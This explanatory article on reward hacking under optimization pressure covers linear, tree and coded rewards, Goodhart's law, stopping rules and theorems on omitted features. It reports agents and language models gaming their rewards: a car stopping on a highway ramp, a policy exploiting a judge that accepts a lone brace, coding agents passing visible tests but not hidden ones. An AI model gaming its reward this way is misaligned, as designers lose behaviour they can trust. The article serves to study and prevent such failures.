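# Optimization pressure on simple, readable reward functions

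## Readable rewards and optimization pressure

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot's surroundings or a set of coding problems, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training gradually changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Engineers supply the reward function, which is the rule that computes this number. They can train a neural network on people's judgements, which gives a rule that nobody can follow line by line. Or they can use a readable reward, which is a rule short enough for a person to read in full, such as a weighted sum of a few measurements, a small tree of yes/no tests or a few lines of code.

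Agents often find ways to score well without doing what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In a much-cited case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A readable reward should make reward hacking easier to spot because the whole rule is visible, but whether it does depends on how training turns the rule into behaviour.

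### From reward to return

A robot in a corridor is two cells away from a charging dock and should arrive gently. The state describes the current situation, which here is just the distance to the dock (2, 1 or 0 cells). At distance 2, the robot can creep forward one cell or dash forward two. At distance 1, it can only creep. A policy, usually written π, gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state. The reward at every step is minus the current distance, and the run ends at the dock.

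Agents are trained on the return, which is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step's reward counts nine tenths as much as it would have one step earlier. A robot that creeps all the way collects −2 and then −1, for a return of −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9. A robot that dashes finishes after collecting −2, so its return is −2. Because dashing has the higher return, the trained robot dashes and hits the dock at full speed.

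There is a second way to do this sum, and it matters more than it first appears to. The expected return of a policy, J(π), is the average of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) added up over all time steps t, where s is the state and a the action. Now collect the terms by state and action instead of by time. Every visit to the same pair (s, a) earns the same reward R(s, a), so that number comes out as a common factor. What it multiplies is the visit count F(s, a): how often, on average and with later steps discounted, the policy is in state s and takes action a. This gives

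J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

with the sum running over all pairs, which is how Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), write it. For the robot:

| Policy | Creep at 2 (reward −2) | Dash at 2 (reward −2) | Creep at 1 (reward −1) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always creep | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −2.9 |
| Dash | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Toss a coin at 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −2.45 |

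The coin-tossing robot's visit counts and return are both halfway between those of the other two robots, which is what it means for the return to be linear in visit counts. This holds even if R is non-linear in speed or distance, or contains squares, cut-offs or nested conditions, because R still assigns one number to each state and action. The state does have to include everything the reward refers to. For example, if a bonus is given only once, the state must record whether the agent has already received it.

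A reader can see R in the formula by reading the reward function, but can't determine F that way, because F results from the environment and the training process.

### Proxies and exploits

The designer of the docking robot wanted a gentle arrival. Suppose the true objective is worth 1 if the robot creeps into the dock and 0 if it dashes in. Creeping then has a true return of 0.9 and dashing has 0, the reverse of their order under the written reward. The written reward is a proxy, used in place of the true objective because it is easier to measure or optimize. Skalse and colleagues call such a pair hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. An exploit is behaviour that raises the proxy without improving the true objective.

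Other definitions are stricter. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition should exclude rewards that were unrelated to the true objective from the start, and that it needs a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the true return of a reference policy as that threshold. If the reference robot wanders about and never docks, its true return is 0. The dashing robot's true return is also 0, so it has not hacked the reward by that standard. It has still learned an exploit in the looser sense, and that sense is more useful to a designer who wants to know what training will produce.

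In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) describe three ways a proxy reward can differ from the intended objective, using road traffic as the example. In a misweighting, the reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights, such as too small a penalty on acceleration. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity from the intended one, such as average velocity instead of average commute time. In an error of scope, the reward measures the right quantity in too few places. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

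### What optimization pressure is, and what raises it

A flawed proxy does little harm if nobody optimizes it very hard. Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely the training process searches for behaviour that scores well on the proxy. Pan and colleagues define something close to it, the effective range of policies that the agent can search. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make it a single number, λ. Their agent chooses its behaviour to maximize

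λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from a base policy),

where the divergence measures how far the agent's probabilities have moved from where they started. With λ near zero the agent stays put. As λ grows, the proxy is all that counts.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the amount of optimization pressure matters. A text generator has three possible outputs, which it produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is a fully readable weighted sum, 0.6 times true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant score that is very high for the rare output. The proxy values are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On ordinary outputs the proxy is positively correlated with quality, but its highest value belongs to the worst of the three outputs.

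With these numbers in the trade-off above and λ as the pressure, the average true quality is 0.74 with no optimization. It rises to 0.86 at λ = 20, as the generator drops the mediocre second output. By λ = 200 it has fallen to 0.55, and it approaches 0.4 as λ increases further. The proxy reward rises throughout. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" for the stretch where true reward falls as proxy reward rises.

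In practice, λ is only one of the variables that affect optimization pressure. Pan and colleagues varied several others when they trained agents on nine hand-built proxies in four simulated environments. The main one was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In one environment, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and the proxy was average velocity in place of average commute time. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. Average velocity rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck and the average commute got longer.

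Longer training had a similar effect in an Atari game, where the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. When the researchers gave the traffic agent finer control by letting it choose its acceleration in smaller increments, the proxy stayed about level and the true reward dropped. In a simulated epidemic, more testing gave the agent better observations but also slightly lowered the true reward. However, true reward fell for only five of the nine proxies, so a flaw in the reward does not guarantee an exploit.

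Studies of language models support the point about training but complicate the one about size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the sibling models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks and linked reinforcement learning to substantially more hacking. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found in *SimHack* (2026) that more attempts per problem at each training step can also make exploitation start earlier, because the search is more likely to find a rare trick. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. But there, stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, though never zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that larger models hacked less but did not stop altogether.

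These findings probably don't conflict. A bigger model searches more widely and is also better at the intended task. Its extra ability can go into that task if doing it honestly scores as well as the trick. The trick scored higher on the highway ramp, so the extra ability went into the trick.

### One task, three readable rewards

Readable rewards come in three common forms, and the gentle-docking task fits all of them. The robot can now move freely, with distance measured in metres and speed in metres per second.

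A linear reward is a sum of features, the named quantities that the reward refers to, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

reward = −1.0 × distance − 0.1 × speed

Readable rewards are common in robotics. The *Rewards* page in the documentation for mjlab, a robot-training framework, defines the total reward as a weighted sum of named terms, where a negative weight makes a term a penalty. The robot-arm task Reacher in Gymnasium, a library of training environments, has a distance term with weight 1 and a control-effort term with weight 0.1. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* has more terms. Its reward is higher when the lander is close to the pad and moving slowly, and lower when it tilts. It also adds 10 points for each leg on the ground and subtracts a small amount for each frame of engine use.

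A reward tree sends each situation through yes/no tests of features against cut-off values, or thresholds, until it reaches a leaf that pays a constant amount:

- Is the distance at least 0.1? If yes, the reward is 0.
- If no, is the speed at least 0.2? If yes, the reward is −1. If no, it is +1.

Each leaf of a reward tree covers a box-shaped region of situations. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) grew such trees from people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours. Every reward can be traced through a path of decisions, an advantage that *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) also stresses. In one run on a lunar-landing task, the tree gave a high reward for a height near zero regardless of vertical speed, and the agent came down fast enough to crash. In a second run,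 the researchers spread the same amount of human feedback over more of the training. The new tree penalized descents faster than a threshold of −0.55, and the landings became softer.

A coded reward is a program:

```
def reward(distance, speed, touching):
    r = -distance
    if touching and speed < 0.2:
        r += 10
    return r
```

People write simple, readable reward functions by hand, and since about 2023 language models have written them too. *Eureka*, for instance, has a language model draft a reward program and then revise it based on the training results.

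The three rewards express the same wish, and a designer could defend any of them. They put quite different numbers on the same moments:

| Moment | Linear | Tree | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m away, speed 1.0 | −2.10 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 5 cm away, speed 0.1 | −0.06 | +1 | −0.05 |
| Touching the dock, speed 1.0 | −0.10 | −1 | 0 |
| Touching the dock, speed 0.1 | −0.01 | +1 | +10 |

The linear reward is only 0.09 lower for a hard contact than for a soft one, the same reduction as for being nine centimetres further from the dock for one step. The tree uses gentleness as a cut-off and gives the same reward for touching the dock as for waiting slowly beside it. In the program, gentleness is a condition for receiving a bonus.

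The visit-count formula also differs for each kind of reward. For a linear reward, the return is the sum of each weight times the discounted total of its feature. For a tree, it is the sum of each leaf's reward times the time spent in that leaf, as Bewley and Lecue point out for the undiscounted case. Programs in general have no such formula, but one as short as this one can be split into its branches and treated much like a tree.

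### Four grades of prediction

People who call an exploit predictable or unforeseeable may be referring to different kinds of prediction. There are at least four, and the linear docking reward illustrates them.

1. Existence: some behaviour scores well on this reward without a gentle docking.
2. Feature: speed is the quantity that training will distort.
3. Behaviour: the robot will accelerate all the way and ram the dock.
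4. Onset: ramming will take over after a certain amount of training.

Success in predicting a failure at one grade doesn't guarantee success at the next. In the highway example, a careful reader could have noticed that average velocity is not commute time, and could have guessed that training would raise velocity at the commuters' expense. Predicting that a car would park on the ramp is much more specific. Predicting the network size at which this would happen is more specific still, and Pan and colleagues found that such shifts came suddenly, with little warning.

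*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether knowing a grader's flaws is enough to predict which one training will exploit. The researchers trained a small language model to answer mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace. The study measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 worthless patterns and how often the policy produced each pattern before training. The patterns rarely occur naturally, so the researchers had first planted them at known rates. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of those 12. Multiplying each pattern's acceptance rate by the rate at which the untrained policy produced it correctly identified the first pattern exploited in all 12. Predicting the exploit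 in these runs therefore required information about the policy as well as the judge.

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the agent's attempts are hacks. In their coding experiments, a model that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach onset sooner, and repeated runs of the same set-up reached it at different times. They still forecast the median onset for new set-ups with an error of 11.3%, using a simulator fitted to ten earlier training runs of a smaller model. The forecasts did not use the text of the reward.

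### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether simpler rewards are safer. Some argue that every added term or condition gives the search one more thing to exploit. But a short rule leaves out most of what people care about. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a reward would have to contain an impractically large amount of information to stay safe when a sufficiently capable agent optimizes it.

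The other dispute is over whether being able to read a reward function means being able to foresee the behaviour it will produce. *GRACE* (2025), a method in which language models write rewards as Python code, calls these rewards "inherently interpretable and verifiable". *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, says such programs are relatively easy to interpret and modify, but warns that a precisely implemented program can still be misaligned with the behaviour its designer intended.

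## Why linear rewards push agents to extremes

A readable reward mentions only a few of the things its designer cares about. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He was commenting in a debate on the website Edge that Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) had started.

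The docking robot in the corridor is a small example. Its reward depended on distance but not speed, and the trained robot dashed. *Edge instantiation* describes the same tendency in a system told to maximize the number of smiling faces, which scores highest by making each face as small as possible. On this view, the vagueness of the word "smile" is only part of the problem, because the highest-scoring solutions tend to lie at the edge of what is possible.

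*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that Russell's claim isn't obviously true. The claim probably holds when a system pushes the variables in its objective to unusual values, but it may fail when those variables only need to reach ordinary values. Whether it holds therefore depends on the form of the reward, and a linear reward is the easiest case to work through.

### Corners

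Suppose an agent can allocate up to 10 units between two features, a and b, and its reward is 3a + 2b. Neither feature can be negative, so the possible combinations form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10).

Any unspent budget is wasted, so the optimum lies on the line a + b = 10. Moving one unit from b to a adds 3 to the reward and subtracts 2. The net gain is 1 for every unit moved, so the reward is highest when the whole budget goes to a, at (10, 0).

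The same reasoning works for any linear function over a bounded region with flat sides. Along a straight line, a linear function changes at a constant rate, which may be zero. From any point that isn't a corner, it is possible to move both ways along some line without leaving the region, and at least one of those directions doesn't lower the reward. Moving in that direction until it meets a side, then repeating the process within each side reached, leads to a corner that scores at least as well as the starting point.

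Now suppose the designer's true value is √a + √b, so each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before.

| Allocation | Reward 3a + 2b | Reward 2a + 3b | True value √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 30 | 20 | 3.16 |
| (5, 5) | 25 | 25 | 4.47 |
| (0, 10) | 20 | 30 | 3.16 |

The even split has the highest true value, but an agent optimizing either reward won't choose it. Swapping the weights sends the agent to the opposite corner, which is just as bad.

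This is in one way worse than what Russell describes, because the agent ends up with no b even though the reward gives b a positive weight. In this triangle, only which weight is larger matters. Weights of 300 and 2 lead to the same corner as weights of 2.01 and 2, while weights of 1.99 and 2 lead to the other corner. If the weights are equal, every split of the full budget ties. No choice of weights makes (5, 5) the single best point, although a designer who knows the region can predict the corner from the weights.

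This result depends on the budget's flat edge. If the budget is instead a² + b² ≤ 100, the boundary is an arc, and 3a + 2b is highest at about (8.3, 5.5). The true value there is 5.24, only 1.5% below the best possible 5.32. Along the arc, each further unit of a requires giving up more b than the last, so past that point increasing a lowers 3a + 2b.

### The same geometry in visit counts

In reinforcement learning, when an environment has finitely many states and actions, the visit counts that an agent can achieve also form a flat-sided region. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) builds its analysis on this fact. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. For the corridor robot, the region is a line segment with "always creep" at one end, "dash" at the other, and the coin-tossing robot in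 the middle.

The return is linear in visit counts, so some corner of the region of achievable visit counts is always optimal. That holds for reward trees and programs too, so a corner of this region need not mean extreme behaviour. For example, "always creep" is a corner, and it is exactly what the designer wanted. A linear reward differs in that its return depends only on the discounted totals of its features. Those totals are weighted sums of visit counts, so the achievable totals also form a flat-sided region, and a linear reward has an optimum at one of its corners. How extreme that corner is depends on the region's shape. If the region has many short sides, its boundary is close to an arc and the best corner may be mild.

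Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to explain Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They use the term for cases where the true reward first rises with the proxy and then falls. The triangle can represent the space of visit counts. Suppose the proxy is 3a + 2b, the true objective is a + 2b, and the agent starts at (1, 1).

| Point on the path | Proxy 3a + 2b | True objective a + 2b |
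|---|---|---|
| Start, (1, 1) | 5 | 3 |
| Reaches the edge, (5.8, 4.2) | 25.8 | 14.2 |
| Ends at the corner, (10, 0) | 30 | 10 |

The agent follows the path on which the proxy rises fastest. It first moves in a straight line in the direction of the proxy's weights, three units of a for every two of b. The true objective rises too, because the angle between its weights and the proxy's is about 30 degrees, less than 90. Once the agent reaches the edge, it can raise the proxy only by sliding along the edge towards (10, 0). This reduces b, which has more weight than a in the true objective.

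A realistic region has many sides, and the path may turn many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases from one leg to the next. Later legs therefore point further away from the proxy's direction and are more likely to reduce the true objective. They use this to explain why more optimization pressure brings more risk.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tests how often optimizing a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the true reward. The experiments use small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. Each experiment draws two random reward functions, treats one as the true reward, and blends the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The falls tended to be larger when the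 proxy was further from the true reward, and were slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to later rewards. The number of states made no significant difference.

The experiment shows that ordinary differences between two reward functions are enough to produce the pattern, without any special trick or bug in the reward. The 19.3% figure is not an estimate of how often hand-written rewards fail, because these proxies came from blending random numbers, whereas a designer chooses a proxy that seems related to the goal.

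### A stopping rule and its price

The geometry also suggests when to stop training. Suppose the designer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's weight vector (after projecting that vector onto the space of possible visit counts). Until then, every possible true reward within that angle of the proxy must still be rising, but once the gain drops below the threshold, at least one of them would fall.

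In the triangle, the weight vector (3, 2) has a length of about 3.6 and the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, so the threshold is about 1.8. The reward rises by 3.6 per unit of distance on the first leg, but by only 0.7 on the slide along the edge. Because 0.7 is below the threshold, the agent stops at (5.8, 4.2), where the true objective is highest on the path.

The rule is pessimistic because it protects against every true reward within the angle. If the true objective had been 3a + b, which is also within 30 degrees, stopping at the edge would have scored 21.6 and continuing to the corner 30. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but the average reward it gave up ranged from 10% in random environments to 44% in cliff grids.

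It also needs a reliable estimate of θ. If the real angle is larger than the designer believes, the guarantee no longer holds. The angle is easy to misjudge because it depends on all states and actions, including those that nobody has yet seen the agent reach. A proxy can agree with the true objective on all familiar behaviour and still be at a large angle to it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the stopping point to learn more about the true objective, then resuming with a better proxy.

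### Features that the reward leaves out

Russell's claim was about variables that the objective doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned it into a mathematical model with these parts:

- The state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes that a person cares about.
- The person's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing, so more of any attribute is always better.
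- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing. More of anything uses up some shared resource.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound, bᵢ.
- The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

The robot in the model changes the world gradually, staying within the feasible states, until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value or grows without limit. The model includes no other assumptions about the robot's route.

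Their first theorem shows that, for any continuous, strictly increasing proxy, if the state settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. Suppose the state has settled with some unmentioned attribute k still above its minimum. The robot could then lower k slightly, which would free some of the resource without changing the proxy, since the proxy ignores k. Spending that resource on an attribute the proxy does mention would raise the proxy. The state therefore wasn't the best one for the proxy, and the robot can't have settled there.

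The last step works only if the proxy is strictly increasing. If the proxy gives no credit for a above 6, then once a reaches 6, moving resources from b to a no longer raises the proxy, and the proof fails. This is why saturating functions are proposed as a remedy.

Nonlinear rewards can also push agents to extremes. An agent dividing a budget of 10 between features a and b gives all of it to a if its proxy is √a, just as it would if the proxy were 3a. If the proxy is √a + √b, the agent splits the budget evenly. Diminishing returns can therefore protect a feature that is in the reward, but not one that the designer left out.

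Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which pushing an attribute to its minimum becomes disastrous. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Under this condition, full optimization of any incomplete proxy pushes utility down to any chosen level or below, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. This general guarantee doesn't hold without the condition.

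The proof extends the same trade. The set of states with a utility of at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an attribute the proxy omits a little further and use the freed resource to raise one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so a robot that fully optimizes the proxy must leave the set. Compactness tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, or uses more of the resource, than the one before.

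One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, but it optimizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting point. It ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy counts.

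The best allocation is 5 of each attribute, for a utility of 20. The proxy is highest with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. The loss is limited. For unlimited harm, well-being would have to fall far below zero and keep freeing resources as it fell, but under the sum of squares, a large negative value uses as much of the budget as a large positive one.

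Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, found the results sound but had doubts about the setting. One thought that the results depended heavily on the assumptions of strict increase and that the model was too restricted to apply directly to real reinforcement-learning problems. Another noted that realistic problems have millions of states. A reviewer who disagreed with the whole set-up said that it assumes an agent that can perform arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers build systems for specific tasks and test them.

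These doubts are strong reasons not to read the second theorem as a forecast of catastrophe, but they weaken the first theorem less. The trade in the first theorem's proof requires only one neglected attribute that can still fall and one rewarded attribute that can rise using the resources this frees. A narrow agent can make that trade, as the docking robot does when it docks less gently to arrive sooner.

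Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose that people replace the proxy as the world changes. At each stage, the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most utility gained per unit of resource. If the robot doesn't destroy resources, utility then rises whenever the proxy does, at least near the current state. As one reviewer pointed out, finding the most sensitive attributes requires the true utility function, which a designer could simply use as the reward.

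### When maximizing a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Neth looks for a better account of when this kind of optimization is harmful.

Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. The true value is x + y, both features must be at least 0, and the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about (4.25, 0), with a true value of 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), with a value of 4.

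Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference between them. The lower bound on beauty limits the damage, and the theorem guarantees harm only when such bounds are low enough. Compactness is also too demanding because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. Neth points out that proxies can obviously fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

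Neth offers two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps some unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then can't produce the best outcome, since it drives all the unmentioned features to their minimums. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. The world that starts at (2, 2) doesn't meet this second condition, but the world that starts at (3, 3) does, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25.

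Actual Balance is the more useful of the two to someone writing a reward because it gives them a question to ask about a particular task: does the reward omit anything whose complete loss would outweigh every possible gain? For a delivery robot, the condition of the parcels is an obvious candidate. Neth acknowledges that these results describe only the end of optimization. They don't determine how soon the harm begins, and some optimization of the proxy may improve matters first.

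### If values really are linear

Choosing a corner is correct if the true objective is linear and the weights are right. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that extremes can be optimal even when the weights are uncertain. In its example, a robot can stand on a left square, a right square or the one between them. The correct reward is either 1 for each turn on the left or 1 for each turn on the right, and the robot assigns these probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. Its best policy is to go left and stay there.

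A robot that alternates between the two sides wastes turns on the middle square, which gives no reward under either reward function. So someone who favours the right square, but doesn't know in advance which side the robot will consider more likely, should still prefer a robot that commits to the likelier side, even though it seems unfair for such a small difference in probability to decide the outcome.

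The conclusion changes if returns diminish even slightly. Armstrong shrinks the reward for another turn on a square to 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there. The best policy then keeps returning to both squares forever, with any discounting of later rewards and any nonzero probabilities for the two reward functions. A good compromise can also change the result. If another square gives 0.7 under the left reward function and 0.5 under the right one, its expected reward is 0.60 per turn, against 0.50 for the left square, so the robot should go there.

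Armstrong relates these cases to the Pareto boundary, the set of policies that can't do better on one reward function without doing worse on another. Small errors in the weights have small effects if the boundary is rounded, but if it is flat, they can move the outcome from one end to the other, as in the triangle.

Under this argument, linear rewards still push agents to extremes, but the fault lies in choosing a linear reward. Extremes seem alarming because people know that their values have diminishing returns, yet they write linear rewards anyway. Armstrong's defence also assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. As Armstrong says, this is rarely true for designers, because a simple proxy tends to omit the same important things every time. Rohin Shah, a researcher, commented on the post that the argument also assumes the robot can't learn more about the true reward.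 If it can, committing early is almost always worse.

Diminishing returns can be written into the reward, but a commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* noted that their exact shape may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate of decline can cause milder versions of the same problem.

### States that the agent can't reach

A real agent may be unable to reach the far corner of a region drawn on paper. Motors have top speeds, batteries run down, and training explores only a small part of what is physically possible. Neth similarly allows that events outside the optimizer's control may keep it from minimizing every unmentioned feature. The trade in the first theorem also needs a shared resource. A robot's speed doesn't compete with the colour of its paint, so a reward for speed gives the robot no reason to change the paint.

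Limits like these can remove the harm entirely. Suppose the agent with the budget of 10 can't physically raise a above 6. The optimum of 3a + 2b then moves to (6, 4), where the true value is 4.45, almost as high as at the even split. The docking robot would be harmless if its motor couldn't exceed a gentle speed.

The reward still pushes the agent towards the boundary, but the agent stops at a nearer corner. Whether that corner is acceptable depends on the environment, which can change even if the reward doesn't. A stronger motor, a longer training run or finer control, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments, may put more states within reach. Limits on which states an agent can reach are therefore a good reason to doubt that it will go to a particular extreme, but they don't justify using the same reward with a more capable agent.

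### Agents that don't maximize reward

The policy with the highest return lies at a corner, but training may never produce it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it is a mistake to think of trained agents as reward maximizers. The essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions. In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin, the robot gets better at recognizing trash and picking it up. It doesn't automatically come to want the button pressed, because thoughts about the button didn't lead to the reward.

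In Turner's view, textbook proofs that reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy don't show that trained agents will maximize reward, because the proofs rely on conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as thorough exploration. An agent that tried every action at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show it either, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies high reward, such as reaching the goal.

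The experiments by Lyu and colleagues fit this account, since what the model already produced partly determined which exploit took hold first. By the same logic, an agent may never find a corner that requires behaviour it has never tried.

But the dashing robot can learn to dash without wanting reward or even representing it. It only has to dash now and then during training and collect more reward when it does. Linear rewards suit this gradual reinforcement particularly well, because each slightly more extreme allocation earns more than the last. In the triangle, moving one unit from b to a gains 1 at (5, 5) and still gains 1 at (9, 1), so training can reach the corner in small steps without having explored it first. An exploit that scores badly until the agent has mastered all of it is much harder to reach this way.

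Turner still finds it useful to ask which policies would score highest, mostly as a way to come up with possible failures. The next step is to check whether training could plausibly produce each failure.

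## How agents exploit thresholds in tree and rule rewards

A linear reward increases with every further unit of a feature, whereas a tree's reward changes only when the agent crosses a threshold into another leaf. This removes much of the agent's incentive to push features to extremes, but the exact position of each threshold matters a great deal.

### What a box leaves free

The leaves of a reward tree divide the possible situations into boxes, and every situation in a box gets the same reward. A list of if-then rules with constant rewards works the same way. In the docking tree, the box with a reward of +1 covers distances below 10 centimetres and speeds below 0.2 metres per second.

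A policy's total reward depends only on how it divides its time among the boxes. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, without discounting, and the robot enters the +1 box on step 21 and stays there. It collects 80 whether it touches the dock or waits nine centimetres short of it.

The robot therefore gains nothing by going past the edge of the box or by slowing down further once inside, since a speed of 0.19 earns as much as a speed of 0.01. If bumping the dock might briefly push its speed over 0.2, stopping just inside the box scores better than docking.

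Any quantity that the box doesn't test is free to change. The docking tree doesn't test heading, so the robot may end up sideways to the dock. Heading doesn't affect the time spent in the box, so training can leave it at any value. Approach speed does affect that time. The tree tests speed only within 10 centimetres of the dock, and a faster approach means more steps in the +1 box. A robot that arrives on step 6 collects 95 instead of 80, so training pushes the approach speed as high as the brakes allow. Someone who sees a speed test in the tree can easily miss that it covers only the last 10 centimetres.

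None of this does any harm if the designer is indifferent between the situations in a box. A rule that rewards staying above an altitude of 50 gives an aircraft no reason to climb to 5,000, whereas a linear reward for altitude would. Extra leaves can also limit the damage. If the tree gave +2 for being within one centimetre of the dock at low speed, the robot would continue to within that distance before stopping. The size of the highest-reward box that the agent can reach matters most, and that box can only be narrow along features that somebody thought to test.

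### Growing a tree from comparisons

In an early experiment with reward trees, which people can also write by hand, Bewley and Lecue had an algorithm grow the trees from people's judgements. A person watches two recorded runs side by side and rates which is better on a scale from 0 to 10. From many of these ratings, the algorithm estimates a score for each run. Because the ratings cover whole runs rather than individual steps, the algorithm divides each run's score evenly among its steps. A leaf's reward is the average score of all the steps that fall in it.

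For example, suppose two ten-step runs score 10 and 0, or 1 and 0 per step. The good run spends eight steps near the goal and two far from it, and the bad run does the reverse. The "near" leaf gets a reward of 0.8 and the "far" leaf gets 0.2. The far leaf's reward is above zero only because the good run passed through it.

The tree starts as a single leaf. At each stage, the algorithm considers splitting every leaf on every feature, using every value in the compared runs as a possible cut-off. It picks the split that makes the scores within each leaf most alike. Once the tree reaches its maximum of 100 leaves, the algorithm undoes the splits one at a time and keeps the version that best predicts the person's choices, after a small penalty for each leaf. The result is usually a small tree, with nine leaves, for example.

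The edges of the boxes therefore depend on which runs the person has compared. For instance, a cut-off between soft landings and crashes is unlikely to appear until the person has compared the two.

Bewley and Lecue tried the method on four simulated tasks, with a budget of 600 to 620 comparisons for each, or about an hour of a person's time:

- *Pendulum*: swing a pole upright and keep it there.
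- *LunarLander*: bring a craft down gently on a landing pad.
- *FoodLava*: cross a small maze to a food area while avoiding lava.
- *RoboCar*: drive a car around obstacles to a goal.

The first experiments tested how well the trees could do by replacing the person with a program that compared runs using each task's original, hand-written reward. Agents trained on the resulting trees matched agents trained on the original reward in Pendulum and RoboCar, and did slightly worse in the other two tasks. With comparisons from 62 people, the method did nearly as well in LunarLander and Pendulum. It failed in FoodLava and in RoboCar, where reading the tree later revealed the cause.

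### Boxes that were too loose

FoodLava is a good test of thresholds because its original reward is a small tree. In its 10 by 10 maze, an agent earns +1 per step in the food area (where both coordinates are at least 8), −1 per step in the lava, and 0 elsewhere. A learned tree could copy this reward exactly, so any failure must come from where it places its thresholds, not from an inability of trees to represent the reward.

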